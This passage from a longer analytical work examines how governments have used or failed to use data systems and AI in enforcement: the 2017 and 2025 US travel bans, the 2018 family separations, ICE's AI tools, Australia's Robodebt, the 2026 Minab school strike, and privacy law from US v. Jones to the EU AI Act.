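Xinjiang shows that a rich and determined government can solve the last-mile problem for a time. The region had police stations on street corners, 200,000 officials visiting homes and an app that checked their work. The problem is more serious for a government that cannot pay so many people, or that depends on reluctant police, as the Germans did in Brussels.

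Automatic penalties also reduce the work of enforcement. A health code that turns red can keep someone at home without a visit from the police. The alarm that went off when Alim entered the mall can do the same, although it worked only because officers were ready to respond. Russia's military draft register goes further by blocking loans and property sales. Such penalties work against people who need banks, trains and shops, but are much less effective against a crowd that is already in the street.

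Robots could eventually take over some of the physical work. At a police technology fair in eastern China in September 2026, a company displayed a robot dog that fires a net at someone who raises a knife. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) reports that the dog is trained to respond on its own to more than 200 situations. A demonstration at a fair is weak evidence of what the dog could do in a riot, and an officer would still have to take the person into custody. In Wuxi, police already use robots to direct traffic and carry supplies, but the robots work alongside officers and send reports to a command center staffed by people.

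Recent events in Iran show what can happen when surveillance fails to deter people. After protests in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to identify women who broke its headscarf rules, but many women continued to defy them. In January 2026, millions demonstrated in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the government's survival to extreme violence, including live ammunition and foreign militias, and say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The government had enough armed men willing to shoot, and the foreign militias let it rely less on Iranians who might have refused.

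## The United States travel ban of 2017 and immigration enforcement since

Unlike Iran's government when it shot protesters, a government with working courts has to defend its actions before judges, and careless work can lose it the case. On January 27, 2017, a week after taking office, President Donald Trump signed an executive order barring travelers from seven mostly Muslim countries. Judges blocked it within a week, and no version took full effect until December. Americans still disagree about whether the policy did harm. The administration said it kept out people whom the United States could not check for links to terrorism, while critics said it was meant to keep out Muslims.

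### A Friday afternoon in January

The order suspended entry for 90 days from Iran, Iraq, Libya, Somalia, Sudan, Syria and Yemen. It also stopped refugee admissions for 120 days and barred Syrian refugees indefinitely. Trump signed it at 4:43 p.m. on a Friday, and it took effect immediately, while some affected travelers were in the air.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which had to enforce the order, had almost no warning. According to *DHS Implementation of Executive Order #13769* (2018), a report by the Office of Inspector General, the Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog, the head of CBP got his fullest summary of the order from congressional staff. When the department's leaders held a conference call at 6 p.m., they still had no copy of the signed text. Nobody had settled whether it applied to green card holders, who have the right to live in the United States permanently.

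Wittes (2017), in *Malevolence Tempered by Incompetence*, argued that the president could lawfully have done much of what the order was meant to do, but that its drafters had made it easy to challenge in court. It was unclear, for example, whether people from the seven countries could still apply for asylum. Justice Department lawyers had approved the order "with respect to form and legality", although Wittes relied on news reports suggesting that no competent lawyer had reviewed it. DHS OIG notes that the Justice Department memo did not analyze the rights of green card holders.

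On Saturday night a judge in New York halted removals nationwide, and on February 3 a judge in Washington State blocked the travel restrictions altogether. CBP processed 1,976 travelers under the order and admitted 90% of them, mostly by granting waivers. Many more never reached an American airport. The government revoked between 60,000 and 100,000 visas, according to *The Trump Administration and the Breakdown of Intra-Executive Legal Process* (Eggleston and Elbogen, 2018). CBP also told airlines not to board affected passengers, and kept doing so after a judge in Los Angeles ordered it not to block them. The inspector general believed CBP had violated two court orders. DHS disagreed and called the inspector general's report "methodologically flawed", according to Fox News. The administration called the rollout "a massive success story", according to The Week's *Trump's travel ban implementation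 was rocky*.

### Three versions and a Supreme Court decision

| | January 2017 | March 2017 | September 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Seven | Six, without Iraq | Eight, including North Korea and Venezuela |
| Length | 90 days | 90 days | No end date |
| Green card holders | Unclear at first | Exempt | Exempt |
| Preparation | Little review by agencies | Rewritten after defeats in court | Review of every country's information sharing |
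| In court | Blocked after a week | Blocked, then partly in force from June | Blocked, then fully in force from December |

For the September version, DHS set a standard for what other governments should provide, such as electronic passports, reports of stolen passports and information about suspected terrorists. It found that 16 countries fell short and another 31 were at risk. After 50 days of diplomacy, eight countries still fell short. The administration left Iraq, a close partner against the Islamic State, out of the ban and added Somalia, whose government did not control its territory. It said the restrictions would protect the country and encourage other governments to share more.

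In June 2018 the Supreme Court upheld this version by five votes to four in *Trump v. Hawaii*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that immigration law lets the president suspend the entry of any group of foreigners if he finds that admitting them would harm the national interest. On religious discrimination, the majority applied a lenient test, asking whether the policy could reasonably be explained by something other than hostility to Muslims. They thought it could, because the policy did not mention religion, covered 8% of the world's Muslims, and applied to countries that Congress or earlier administrations had already labeled as security risks. Three mostly Muslim countries had also come off the list since January 2017, and the policy allowed exceptions and waivers.

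Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that Trump had campaigned on a "total and complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States", and that a reasonable observer would see the ban as the result. Justice Stephen Breyer doubted that the government was applying the ban's exceptions in practice. In the first three months of 2018 it issued 258 student visas to applicants from Iran, Libya, Yemen and Somalia, less than a quarter of the 2016 rate. One consular official called the waiver process "window dressing" in a sworn statement. Breyer acknowledged that the government had not yet had a chance to answer this evidence, and wanted a lower court to examine it.

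The decision settled whether the president had the power to impose the ban, but it left open whether the ban made anyone safer, and there is little evidence on that question. DHS OIG found no sign that the extra checks under the January order had detected anyone linked to terrorism, but those checks lasted only a week.

### What the bad drafting changed

The administration lost about ten months between the first order and December 2017. A better-prepared ban would have stopped many people who traveled during that time. The later versions also covered fewer people in some respects, since they exempted green card holders and removed Iraq from the list, and they dropped the preference for refugees from religious minorities.

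The president's powers and aims stayed the same. The January restrictions would have expired after 90 days unless he extended them, while the September version lasted until President Joe Biden revoked it in January 2021. Wittes had warned that any relief the incompetence brought might be small and brief, and it had already ended for people applying for visas in 2018.

Better drafting would probably have shortened the delay without removing it. Eggleston and Elbogen argue that careless preparation damaged the policy in court, because judges in Maryland and Virginia treated the lack of consultation as evidence that national security was not the real motive. Eggleston, who had been President Barack Obama's White House counsel, was hardly neutral, but the Supreme Court's majority also gave weight to the worldwide review when it upheld the third version. However, the March version had already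 corrected the worst mistakes, and judges still blocked it, partly because of what Trump had said about Muslims.

The confusion may also have been deliberate. Trump's adviser Steve Bannon later said he had wanted protesters to show up at the airports and riot. If he planned the confusion, he planned it badly, because its main effect was a string of defeats in an area where courts usually defer to the president (Cordero and Jurecic, 2018, *From the Travel Ban to Family Separations*).

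### The ban of June 2025

Trump's second administration prepared more carefully. He ordered a review of vetting on his first day back in office, and on June 4, 2025, he barred most travelers from 12 countries and restricted travel from seven more. This time the ban took effect five days after he signed it. It exempted green card holders and left existing visas valid, so lawyers had no stranded passengers to help at the airports. In December he extended the restrictions to 39 countries in total.

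The administration cited poor vetting and high numbers of visitors who overstayed their visas. Trump also mentioned an attack that took place in Boulder, Colorado, three days before the June announcement, but the suspect was Egyptian and Egypt was not on the list. Wittes had similarly objected in 2017 that the order left out Saudi Arabia and Egypt, the home countries of most of the September 11 hijackers.

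The 2025 ban started smoothly partly because officials had prepared for it. They had also carried out a travel ban before, and the government could now rely on *Trump v. Hawaii*, which left opponents with far fewer legal arguments. Nothing in the public record suggests that officials needed AI.

### Whether AI would have caught the mistakes of 2017

A current language model would probably find most of the faults in the January order within minutes, including that it gave agencies no time to prepare, did not exempt green card holders, and invited a discrimination claim by favoring religious minorities. Any experienced immigration lawyer in the government could have found the same faults, but the White House did not consult those lawyers.

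AI would remove one possible reason for leaving them out. Officials who fear leaks or objections can ask a model in private, as Putin's planners could have done before invading Ukraine. Fear of leaks would have been reasonable, since the news site Vox published a draft of the order two days before Trump signed it.

At least one fault seems to have been a choice, though. DHS concluded on the Friday night that the order did not cover green card holders, and the White House overruled it, according to a CNN report that Wittes cites. Dorf (2018), in *Travel Ban 1.0*, argues that Trump's aides were trying to carry out as much as possible of his campaign promise to shut out Muslims. This is a hostile critic's guess about their motives, but it fits what they did. Aides who rejected the department's reading could have ignored an AI model's advice just as easily, and no draft could have erased the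 campaign speeches.

The administration took 38 days to replace the January order with a second version that lacked its worst errors, so AI could have saved roughly five weeks if it had produced a sound first draft. The review behind the September version would have been harder to speed up. Software could have compared the passport and crime records of 200 countries in a few days, but the 50 days of diplomacy depended on how quickly other governments answered.

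### The family separations of 2018

Poor preparation made the next big immigration policy more harmful. From May to June 2018, under its Zero Tolerance policy, the government prosecuted adults who crossed the Mexican border illegally and sent their children to shelters funded by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The administration said it was enforcing the law and ending "catch and release", or freeing migrants while their cases were pending. Officials also said they hoped to deter other families from coming.

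The Border Patrol's database could not split a family's record, so an agent who separated a mother from her son had to delete the record and enter the two as unconnected people. Nextgov's *IG* (2019) explains that the deleted record survived in a part of the system that only IT specialists could open. The software had 11 codes for why a family was separated, but none for the Zero Tolerance policy, so agents chose "Criminal History" or "Other Reasons". Some offices kept spreadsheets that other offices could not see.

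Officials knew about the problem. Agents in El Paso had separated about 280 families in a 2017 pilot program and reported that they could not track them properly. Headquarters treated the agents' request for better software as a low priority.

In June 2018 a judge ordered the government to reunite the families it had separated, and staff had to search the records by hand. DHS OIG (2019) reports that the department estimated the government had separated 3,014 children and reunited 2,155, and that the work continued for seven months past the court's deadline. In records covering a longer period, the inspectors found 1,369 children whose possible family ties CBP had not recorded accurately. They could not confirm how many children the government had separated.

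Other audits found similar faults. CBP said it had separated only seven asylum-seeking parents from their children at official border crossings, but DHS OIG (2020) identified at least 60 such families. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that agents had kept inaccurate records of families and separations. At HHS, senior officials had ignored repeated warnings from staff. HHS OIG's *Communication and Management Challenges Impeded HHS’s Response to the Zero-Tolerance Policy* (2020) concludes that the department's poor planning made things worse for many of the children.

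Cordero and Jurecic adapted Wittes's phrase to "malevolence exacerbated by incompetence" for the family separations of 2018. The government separated families efficiently and then could not reunite them, so its incompetence added to the harm. In 2017 incompetence had limited the harm, because the government was bad at keeping people out, which was what critics objected to.

DHS had expected to separate more than 26,000 children, according to Roll Call (2019). Public outrage and a court order, rather than bad records, kept the number far lower. The outrage led Trump to curtail the policy on June 20, and the judge halted most further separations six days later.

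An ordinary database field linking each child to a parent would have prevented much of the harm. AI could have helped afterward by reading thousands of agents' notes overnight and suggesting which adult belonged with which child. It could not have recovered a name that nobody had typed. Staff would also still have had to check each match, because a wrong one might have sent a child to a stranger.

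### Linked databases since 2025

The government now wants to connect its databases, mainly for other purposes. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified data, saying this would reduce waste and fraud. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, has sought tax, health and Social Security records to help find them.

Linking government records sometimes located few people. In the summer of 2025 ICE asked the IRS for the current addresses of 1.28 million people. The IRS could match only about 47,000 of them, less than 4%, to its records, and in November a judge blocked further sharing under tax privacy law. AI could match more names by allowing for different spellings and old addresses, but it would also mistake more people for someone else.

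ICE checked foreign students more successfully, at least at first. In the spring of 2025, 10 to 20 employees ran the names of about 1.3 million students through a federal crime database, an official told a court. They got about 6,400 matches, and the government canceled thousands of students' records, which put their right to stay in doubt. Some of the students had only a traffic offense or a charge that prosecutors had dropped. Students sued across the country, judges ruled for them in dozens of cases, and in late April the government began restoring the records. A small team with ordinary software had threatened thousands of people's right to stay in a few weeks. But the government had also repeated its mistake of January 2017 by acting so carelessly that it gave sympathetic plaintiffs a strong case.

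### What the AI tools do

DHS publishes an inventory of its AI systems, and contracts, court testimony and leaked documents describe others. By early 2026 the tools included the following.

| Tool | What it does | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| ImmigrationOS, from the software company Palantir | Combines case records to help choose whom to arrest and to track who has left | Unclear; much of this is database work |
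| ELITE, also from Palantir | Shows possible targets on a map and scores how likely each is to live at an address | Extracts addresses from documents such as warrants |
| Mobile Fortify | Compares a face photographed on an officer's phone with government photographs | Recognizes the face |
| Tip processing | Summarizes and translates tips from the public | Language models do the reading |
| SAVE | Checks people's citizenship or immigration status, now in bulk and by Social Security number | None needed for the basic check |

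Apart from SAVE, these tools mainly help officers find people. Mobile Fortify lets an officer identify someone who carries no papers, which previously required a trip to an office. ELITE weighs several possible addresses against one another, which a plain address register cannot do. Officers can also use its map to choose a neighborhood where they expect to find many people to arrest.

Both kinds of software make mistakes. The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that Mobile Fortify had given two different wrong names for the same detained woman. One case does not establish an error rate, and ICE has not published one for the app's use in the street. SAVE's errors come largely from outdated Social Security files, which do not always show that an immigrant has become a citizen. Texas used SAVE to check more than 18 million registered voters and flagged 2,724 as possible noncitizens.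 ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported that about a quarter of the 97 people flagged in Travis County had proved their citizenship when they registered.

Careless use of AI causes other errors. In November 2025 a judge in Chicago noted that an immigration agent had asked ChatGPT to write a use-of-force report from one sentence and a few photographs. She thought this might help explain why agents' reports did not match the video. Lawyers can also discredit an officer who lets software invent details in his reports.

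In the best-known mistake of this period, the government deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to a prison in El Salvador in March 2025, although an immigration judge had forbidden his removal to that country. An ICE official called it an "administrative error", and no one has shown that AI was involved. Software could have compared the passenger list with court orders before takeoff. But the official also said that ICE knew about the judge's order, so somebody would still have had to act on the software's alert.

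### Money, staff and AI

The number of people in immigration detention rose from about 40,000 in January 2025 to about 70,000 a year later. AI probably accounts for little of that rise. Detention had reached about 58,000 by the end of June 2025, before Palantir was due to deliver the first version of ImmigrationOS in September. The administration had changed its priorities, moved officers from other federal agencies and recruited local police forces to help.

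In July 2025 Congress gave ICE about $75 billion to spend over four years, most of it for detention. By January 2026, according to DHS, ICE had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000. More beds and officers can increase arrests even if the records don't improve, because officers can stop more people in the street.

Rapid hiring also caused problems, and AI contributed to one of them. ICE used an AI tool to identify recruits with police experience, who needed a four-week online course instead of eight weeks at an academy. NBC News reported in January 2026 that the tool had selected people, including compliance officers, because the word "officer" appeared on their résumés. ICE sent some of them to field offices without the proper training and had to call them back.

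AI may matter more as easy arrests run out. An agency with twice as many officers needs many more addresses to send them to, and software can supply a list every morning. If one address in five is wrong, armed officers making 1,000 visits a day will go to 200 homes where the person they want does not live.

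## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the strike on a school in Minab

An immigration officer who goes to the wrong address may notice the mistake at the door, but Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, often without any official having looked at their cases. In February 2026 the United States hit an Iranian primary school with a missile, reportedly after commanders had bypassed warnings that their information was out of date. Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic and the American campaign used advanced military AI, but both governments acted before they had properly checked their facts.

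### One figure for every fortnight

Australians on benefits report what they earn each fortnight, and their payments fall as their earnings rise. The tax office held one earnings figure for the whole year. Robodebt compared the two records, and if they did not match and the person did not supply payslips, the software divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

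Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the public inquiry into the scheme, explained in The Conversation that this method assumed stable earnings throughout the year, which many people on benefits do not have. Students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the Australian tax year do not coincide.

Suppose someone earns $26,000 from July to December, then loses the job and lives on benefits until June. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in that fortnight.

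| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit due according to the software | – | $100 |
| False debt | – | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to $5,850, although this person reported everything correctly. Suppose someone else earned the same $26,000 between January and June, while claiming benefits, and hid it. That person owes $7,150, the whole benefit, but the software would again calculate $5,850, because the annual total doesn't show when either of them worked.

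### How staff dropped out of the process

A payslip would have distinguished the two. Before the scheme, getting payslips was the job of compliance officers, who investigated mismatches one at a time and could ask employers for records. They averaged income only as a last resort. They handled about 20,000 cases a year, far fewer than the mismatches the computers found, and only the cost of labor kept the government from pursuing the rest.

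The government wanted to recover overpayments and save money. According to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, the scheme began as a pilot in early 2015, and its first version relied on manual work. From 2016 an online system took over much of the process, and at the peak the agency sent about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients now had to find their payslips, sometimes for jobs that had ended years earlier. If they didn't reply, the software averaged their income.

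Mortgage Business reports that between July 2015 and November 2019 the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. The agency, like the Chinese officials who collected grain in 1959, had become much better at collecting than at working out what people owed.

### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law. According to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the inquiry's report describes a scheme known from the start to be inconsistent with that law. The tribunal that hears appeals against benefit decisions later rejected debts calculated by averaging in several cases. An appeal would have produced a court ruling on the method, but the government canceled those debts without appealing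 and kept averaging other people's income.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists the lawyers, the tribunal, the national ombudsman and the information commissioner among the checks that "did not or could not" end the scheme. The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, according to APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologized. His successor, Albanese, quoted the inquiry's finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

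The lawyers had already found the legal problem in 2014, though a language model could have found it too. AI agents could have written to each employer and read the payslips, which was work the agency had taken away from its officers. That would have caught most of the errors if the government had been willing to wait for the answers. An ordinary database would now be enough, because Australian employers report wages to the tax office every payday.

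### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a military platform from Palantir. One strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 people died, including 120 children, while Iranian state media later reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults.

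The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of it. The New York Times (2026) found that the school had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, three public entrances had been opened, a sports field had been marked out and the walls had been painted blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the armed forces with information about targets, still labeled the building as military. Officers at Central Command, which ran the war, used that outdated information to set the missile's coordinates, according to people briefed on the military's preliminary investigation.

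The preliminary investigation found that the United States had fired the missile by mistake. President Trump at first blamed Iran, without evidence, and in July he still doubted that any report could be conclusive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that American forces never target civilians. Israel says it had no part in the strike.

In the most serious allegation, three sources told CNN that senior officers approved strikes after bypassing warnings that old intelligence needed to be verified again. The Pentagon had built these warnings into the platform it uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* reports that two of the sources said the commanders had done this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the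 start of the war, and that it directly contributed to the strike on the school. The sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not confirmed their account.

An officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation report in April, but the command kept it. Members of Congress pressed the Pentagon in July to release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but it had still not published them by November 26.

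### What part AI played

Before the war, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The American version used Anthropic's language model, Claude. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but that humans always made the final decision to fire.

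None of this shows that Maven or Claude chose the school. The United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades, and a former senior defense official told the Post that he would be surprised if the building wasn't already on a list. Officials told The New York Times in March that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. O'Connor summarizes later press accounts in which officials blamed over-reliance on AI, old intelligence and ignored warnings.

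Palantir denies that its software was at fault. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, defended the company in an October interview, published as CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Both companies have an interest in avoiding blame, and outsiders can't check either statement without the Pentagon's findings.

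The same kind of mistake has happened without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three people. The CIA's director told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff was "spread thin".

Staff shortages may have mattered in 2026 too. One of the Post's sources said that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the analysts responsible for keeping records up to date. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Hegseth had also cut the teams that help commanders avoid civilian deaths by 90%. Those teams checked that targets were military sites. A political decision, not AI, therefore removed some of the people who might have noticed the school.

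### Why faster work can let more errors through

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven had matched the output of the roughly 2,000-person cell used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison drew on army exercises and measured output, not how many wrong targets each group would have caught. Some of the 2,000 presumably did work that is no longer needed, but others would have been looking at photographs and asking colleagues whether a building was still in use.

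The Intercept (2026) quotes Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, who said that old imagery is common and that the first image is only the start of an analyst's work. If software produces ten times as many targets and the number of analysts stays the same, each target gets a tenth of the attention. The following invented figures illustrate how quickly errors can grow.

| | Slow targeting | Fast targeting, same checkers | Fast targeting, checks sped up too |
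|---|---|---|---|
| Targets proposed per day | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong targets among them, at 2% | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Wrong targets struck per day | 0.2 | 14 | 2 |

In the second case, striking ten times as fast produces 70 times as many mistaken strikes, although the software is no less accurate than the slow method. Without better checking, the software would have to cut its errors to one-seventieth to bring mistaken strikes back down to 0.2 a day. Even with equally good checks, ten times as many strikes produce ten times as many mistakes.

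Robodebt fits this account closely, because the scheme removed the step where an officer asked for a payslip. Minab fits it less well, because the building had been a school for years before the war and the military had plenty of time to correct its database entry. Even in a slower campaign, the military might have bombed the base next door and relied on the same wrong label. AI probably contributed by letting the military use so many old entries at once, when commanders were least willing to stop and check them.

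Checking afterward can also limit the damage. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the answer matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. After the school strike, Central Command did not order the detailed DIA review that normally follows a noteworthy attack, and it let only a few officers see what the investigators had learned. Cohen's sources said that commanders still launching strikes could have used this information to avoid mistakes. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the DIA review and that the two could not run at once.

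### Systems that did harm without being very capable

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six government and commercial systems to see what lets AI serve authoritarian practices. It found that highly capable models were not necessary. Choices about how to use the systems mattered more, such as linking welfare or transport records to police work, exempting security agencies from the law, and asking staff to make checks without enforcing them. These choices appeared in both democracies and autocracies.

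Their most lethal example is Lavender, software that the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Investigative reports put its error rate at 10% and said that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one analyst could approve 1,000 names in under six hours. The check would catch a woman whom the software had flagged, but not a male nurse whose phone use resembled a militant's. The Israeli army says its analysts verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and its own rules.

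In Moscow, police also used Sfera, a facial recognition system introduced to let metro passengers pay with their faces, to find people who had attended protests. By 2022 it had helped police detain 141 of them. Some said police arrested them before public holidays, when they had not yet protested.

The Australian government expanded Robodebt after its pilot, whereas Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck, a program for detecting welfare fraud, after several audits for bias. The city's testing was slow, but it showed during the pilot that the program was more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship.

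The study shows that a weak system can do great harm, but accuracy still matters. Sfera would have been much less useful to the police if it had often confused one passenger with another. Sania and colleagues chose the six cases partly because enough public information existed about them, and they left the question of which features limit abuse for later work. Their comparison therefore cannot show how often governments that have such systems use them harmfully. But it and the false alarms in Xinjiang both undermine the idea that people are safe from AI until it becomes very good.

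### Whether better models would catch the errors

Speed need not reduce accuracy if software also checks the targets. A model could compare a recent satellite image of each target with the one on file and flag the target for human review if a wall, gate or playground had appeared. The school's play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, so spotting it would not have required secret information or unusual skill. The model could also search the internet for a school at each address. Analysts would have more time for the difficult cases.

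The evidence that machines can catch officials' errors is encouraging, but it mostly comes from other settings. Automatic monitors corrected false pollution readings in China, and a tax model found firms that did not exist. No one has published a test showing that AI reduced mistaken strikes in Iran. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. He adds that AI that only copies existing military work can repeat its errors faster.

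A checking program also needs information from a source other than the one it is checking. In Minab, a program that read only the DIA's record would have confirmed that the school was a military building. In Robodebt, a second program given the same annual income would have calculated the same false debt.

If CNN's sources are right, software warned before the Minab strike that the intelligence was old, and commanders went ahead. A better model might have written a more persuasive warning, with a photograph of the sports field. An officer would have found that harder to ignore than a notice about an old date, but could still have gone ahead with the strike.

 

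Sania and colleagues recommend building safeguards into the system itself, because users can skip a procedure. A targeting platform could refuse to release coordinates until someone had confirmed the building's use that month. Amsterdam's officials would probably have accepted such a safeguard, but commanders in a hurry would want a way to override it. An agency under orders to save money, like the one that ran Robodebt, might never ask for the safeguard. Robodebt's errors brought in revenue until a court case ended the practice.

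## Laws that replace practical limits on surveillance

A court case ended Robodebt because the scheme broke an existing law. Judges have a harder job when a government starts doing something that nobody had banned because it used to be too expensive. The US Supreme Court faced that problem after investigators in Washington, DC, attached a GPS tracker to a car driven by Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner they suspected of dealing drugs, and tracked the car for 28 days. They had violated the terms of their warrant, but the government argued that they did not need one.

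In *US v. Jones* (2012), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that investigators had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, when they followed a car for four weeks using a tracker attached to it. Five justices relied on the fact that the investigators had physically attached the tracker. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the other four, thought this missed the point, since the government could avoid such a rule by persuading carmakers to build in the trackers. In the past, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case.

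### What it costs to follow someone

Alito gave no cost figures. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) calculates the cost of several surveillance methods, valuing an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour and excluding equipment prices.

| Method | Cost per hour | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
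| GPS tracker | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the carrier | $0.04–$4.17 | $30–$2,800 |

The GPS tracker is cheap because agents spend only four hours fitting and removing it and pay a $40 monthly fee. After *Jones*, the FBI said it had to switch off about 3,000 trackers or get warrants for them. To follow that many cars covertly with five agents each, it would have needed 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 it had.

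The legal scholar Harry Surden argued that high costs protect people much as a legal right does, and that lawmakers can replace this protection when technology removes it. Bankston and Soltani build on his idea with a rule of thumb that if a new technique costs at most a tenth as much as the old one, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy and the Fourth Amendment should apply. Beepers cut the cost of following a car by a little more than half, so they would not trigger the rule, which fits the Supreme Court's 1983 decision to let police use them on public roads. A GPS tracker costs about one three-hundredth as much as a beeper over four weeks.

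Bankston and Soltani admit that the number ten is somewhat arbitrary. They expect critics to say that the rule treats efficient policing as unconstitutional. They reply that efficiency is welcome, but a radical increase in police power needs new legal limits.

A more serious weakness is that the rule compares each technique only with the previous generation of technology. Four successive improvements, each making surveillance five times cheaper, would cut its cost by a factor of 625 without triggering the rule. AI prices often fall in steps like these. The rule also doesn't account for bystanders. A "Stingray", a device that imitates a cell tower, costs about as much to operate as a beeper and so doesn't trigger the rule, even though it collects information from other phones nearby.

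The rule does have one advantage over asking what people expect, because a comparison of costs does not depend on what people have got used to. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that privacy law looks to social norms to decide what counts as a violation, and that people can get used to being watched. Such a law protects less privacy as the number of cameras grows.

### Carpenter and the records phones leave behind

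In 2018 the Court went further, deciding by five votes to four in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get a suspect's phone location records from carriers. Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained such records without one. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that officers using phone records do not have to decide in advance whom to follow. Carriers had kept the records for up to five years, so anyone who became a suspect had in effect already been under surveillance.

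Alito dissented in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), although the majority used his reasoning from the GPS case. He thought ordering a company to hand over its records was very different from searching someone's home. Justice Anthony Kennedy, in a dissent excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Carpenter v. United States*, called the new line illogical because police could still obtain years of credit card and telephone records without a warrant, and he thought these revealed far more than a phone's location.

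Kennedy's objection also shows how narrow the new protection was. Six years after *Jones*, the Court restored a lost limit on surveillance for only one kind of record. It did not adopt a test, like Bankston and Soltani's, that other judges could apply to new technologies.

### The rule applied to an AI task

Bankston and Soltani counted only the cost of collecting location data and left out the work of reading it, which AI can now do. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) recalls that the National Security Agency (NSA) once collected far more data than it could analyze. After it had spent billions of dollars, the one success it could point to involved an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball, a journalist who worked on Edward Snowden's leaks from the agency, thinks existing language models could link protesters' anonymous accounts to their names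 and purchases. The philosopher Seth Lazar told him that individual rights were surviving for now on "the good fortune of incompetence".

Suppose police want a file on everyone who attended a march, compiled from public posts and purchased records. An officer costs $50 an hour and needs six hours per person. An AI agent does the same work for $2, and an officer may then spend 12 minutes checking the result. All the figures except the hourly wage are invented.

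| | Officer alone | AI with a human check | AI without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $300 | $12 | $2 |
| Cost for 10,000 people | $3 million | $120,000 | $20,000 |
| Officers needed for a year | 23 | 1 | 0 |

The rule would apply at $30 or less per file, so both AI methods would require a warrant. If the officer spent more than about 34 minutes on each check, the cost would exceed $30 and the police would not need a warrant. This exception fits the rule's purpose, because an hour of human work per file would again limit how many people the police could investigate.

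American courts have not adopted this rule, and Bankston and Soltani left its application to data mining for later work. Police can generally read public posts without a warrant, whether an officer or a computer reads them.

### Bans on particular uses

A legislature can also ban a use of surveillance regardless of how much the surveillance costs. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned, among other things, AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, and AI that infers people's religion or politics from their faces or bodies. It also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras.

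Article 5 also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A member state has to pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval and request it within 24 hours.

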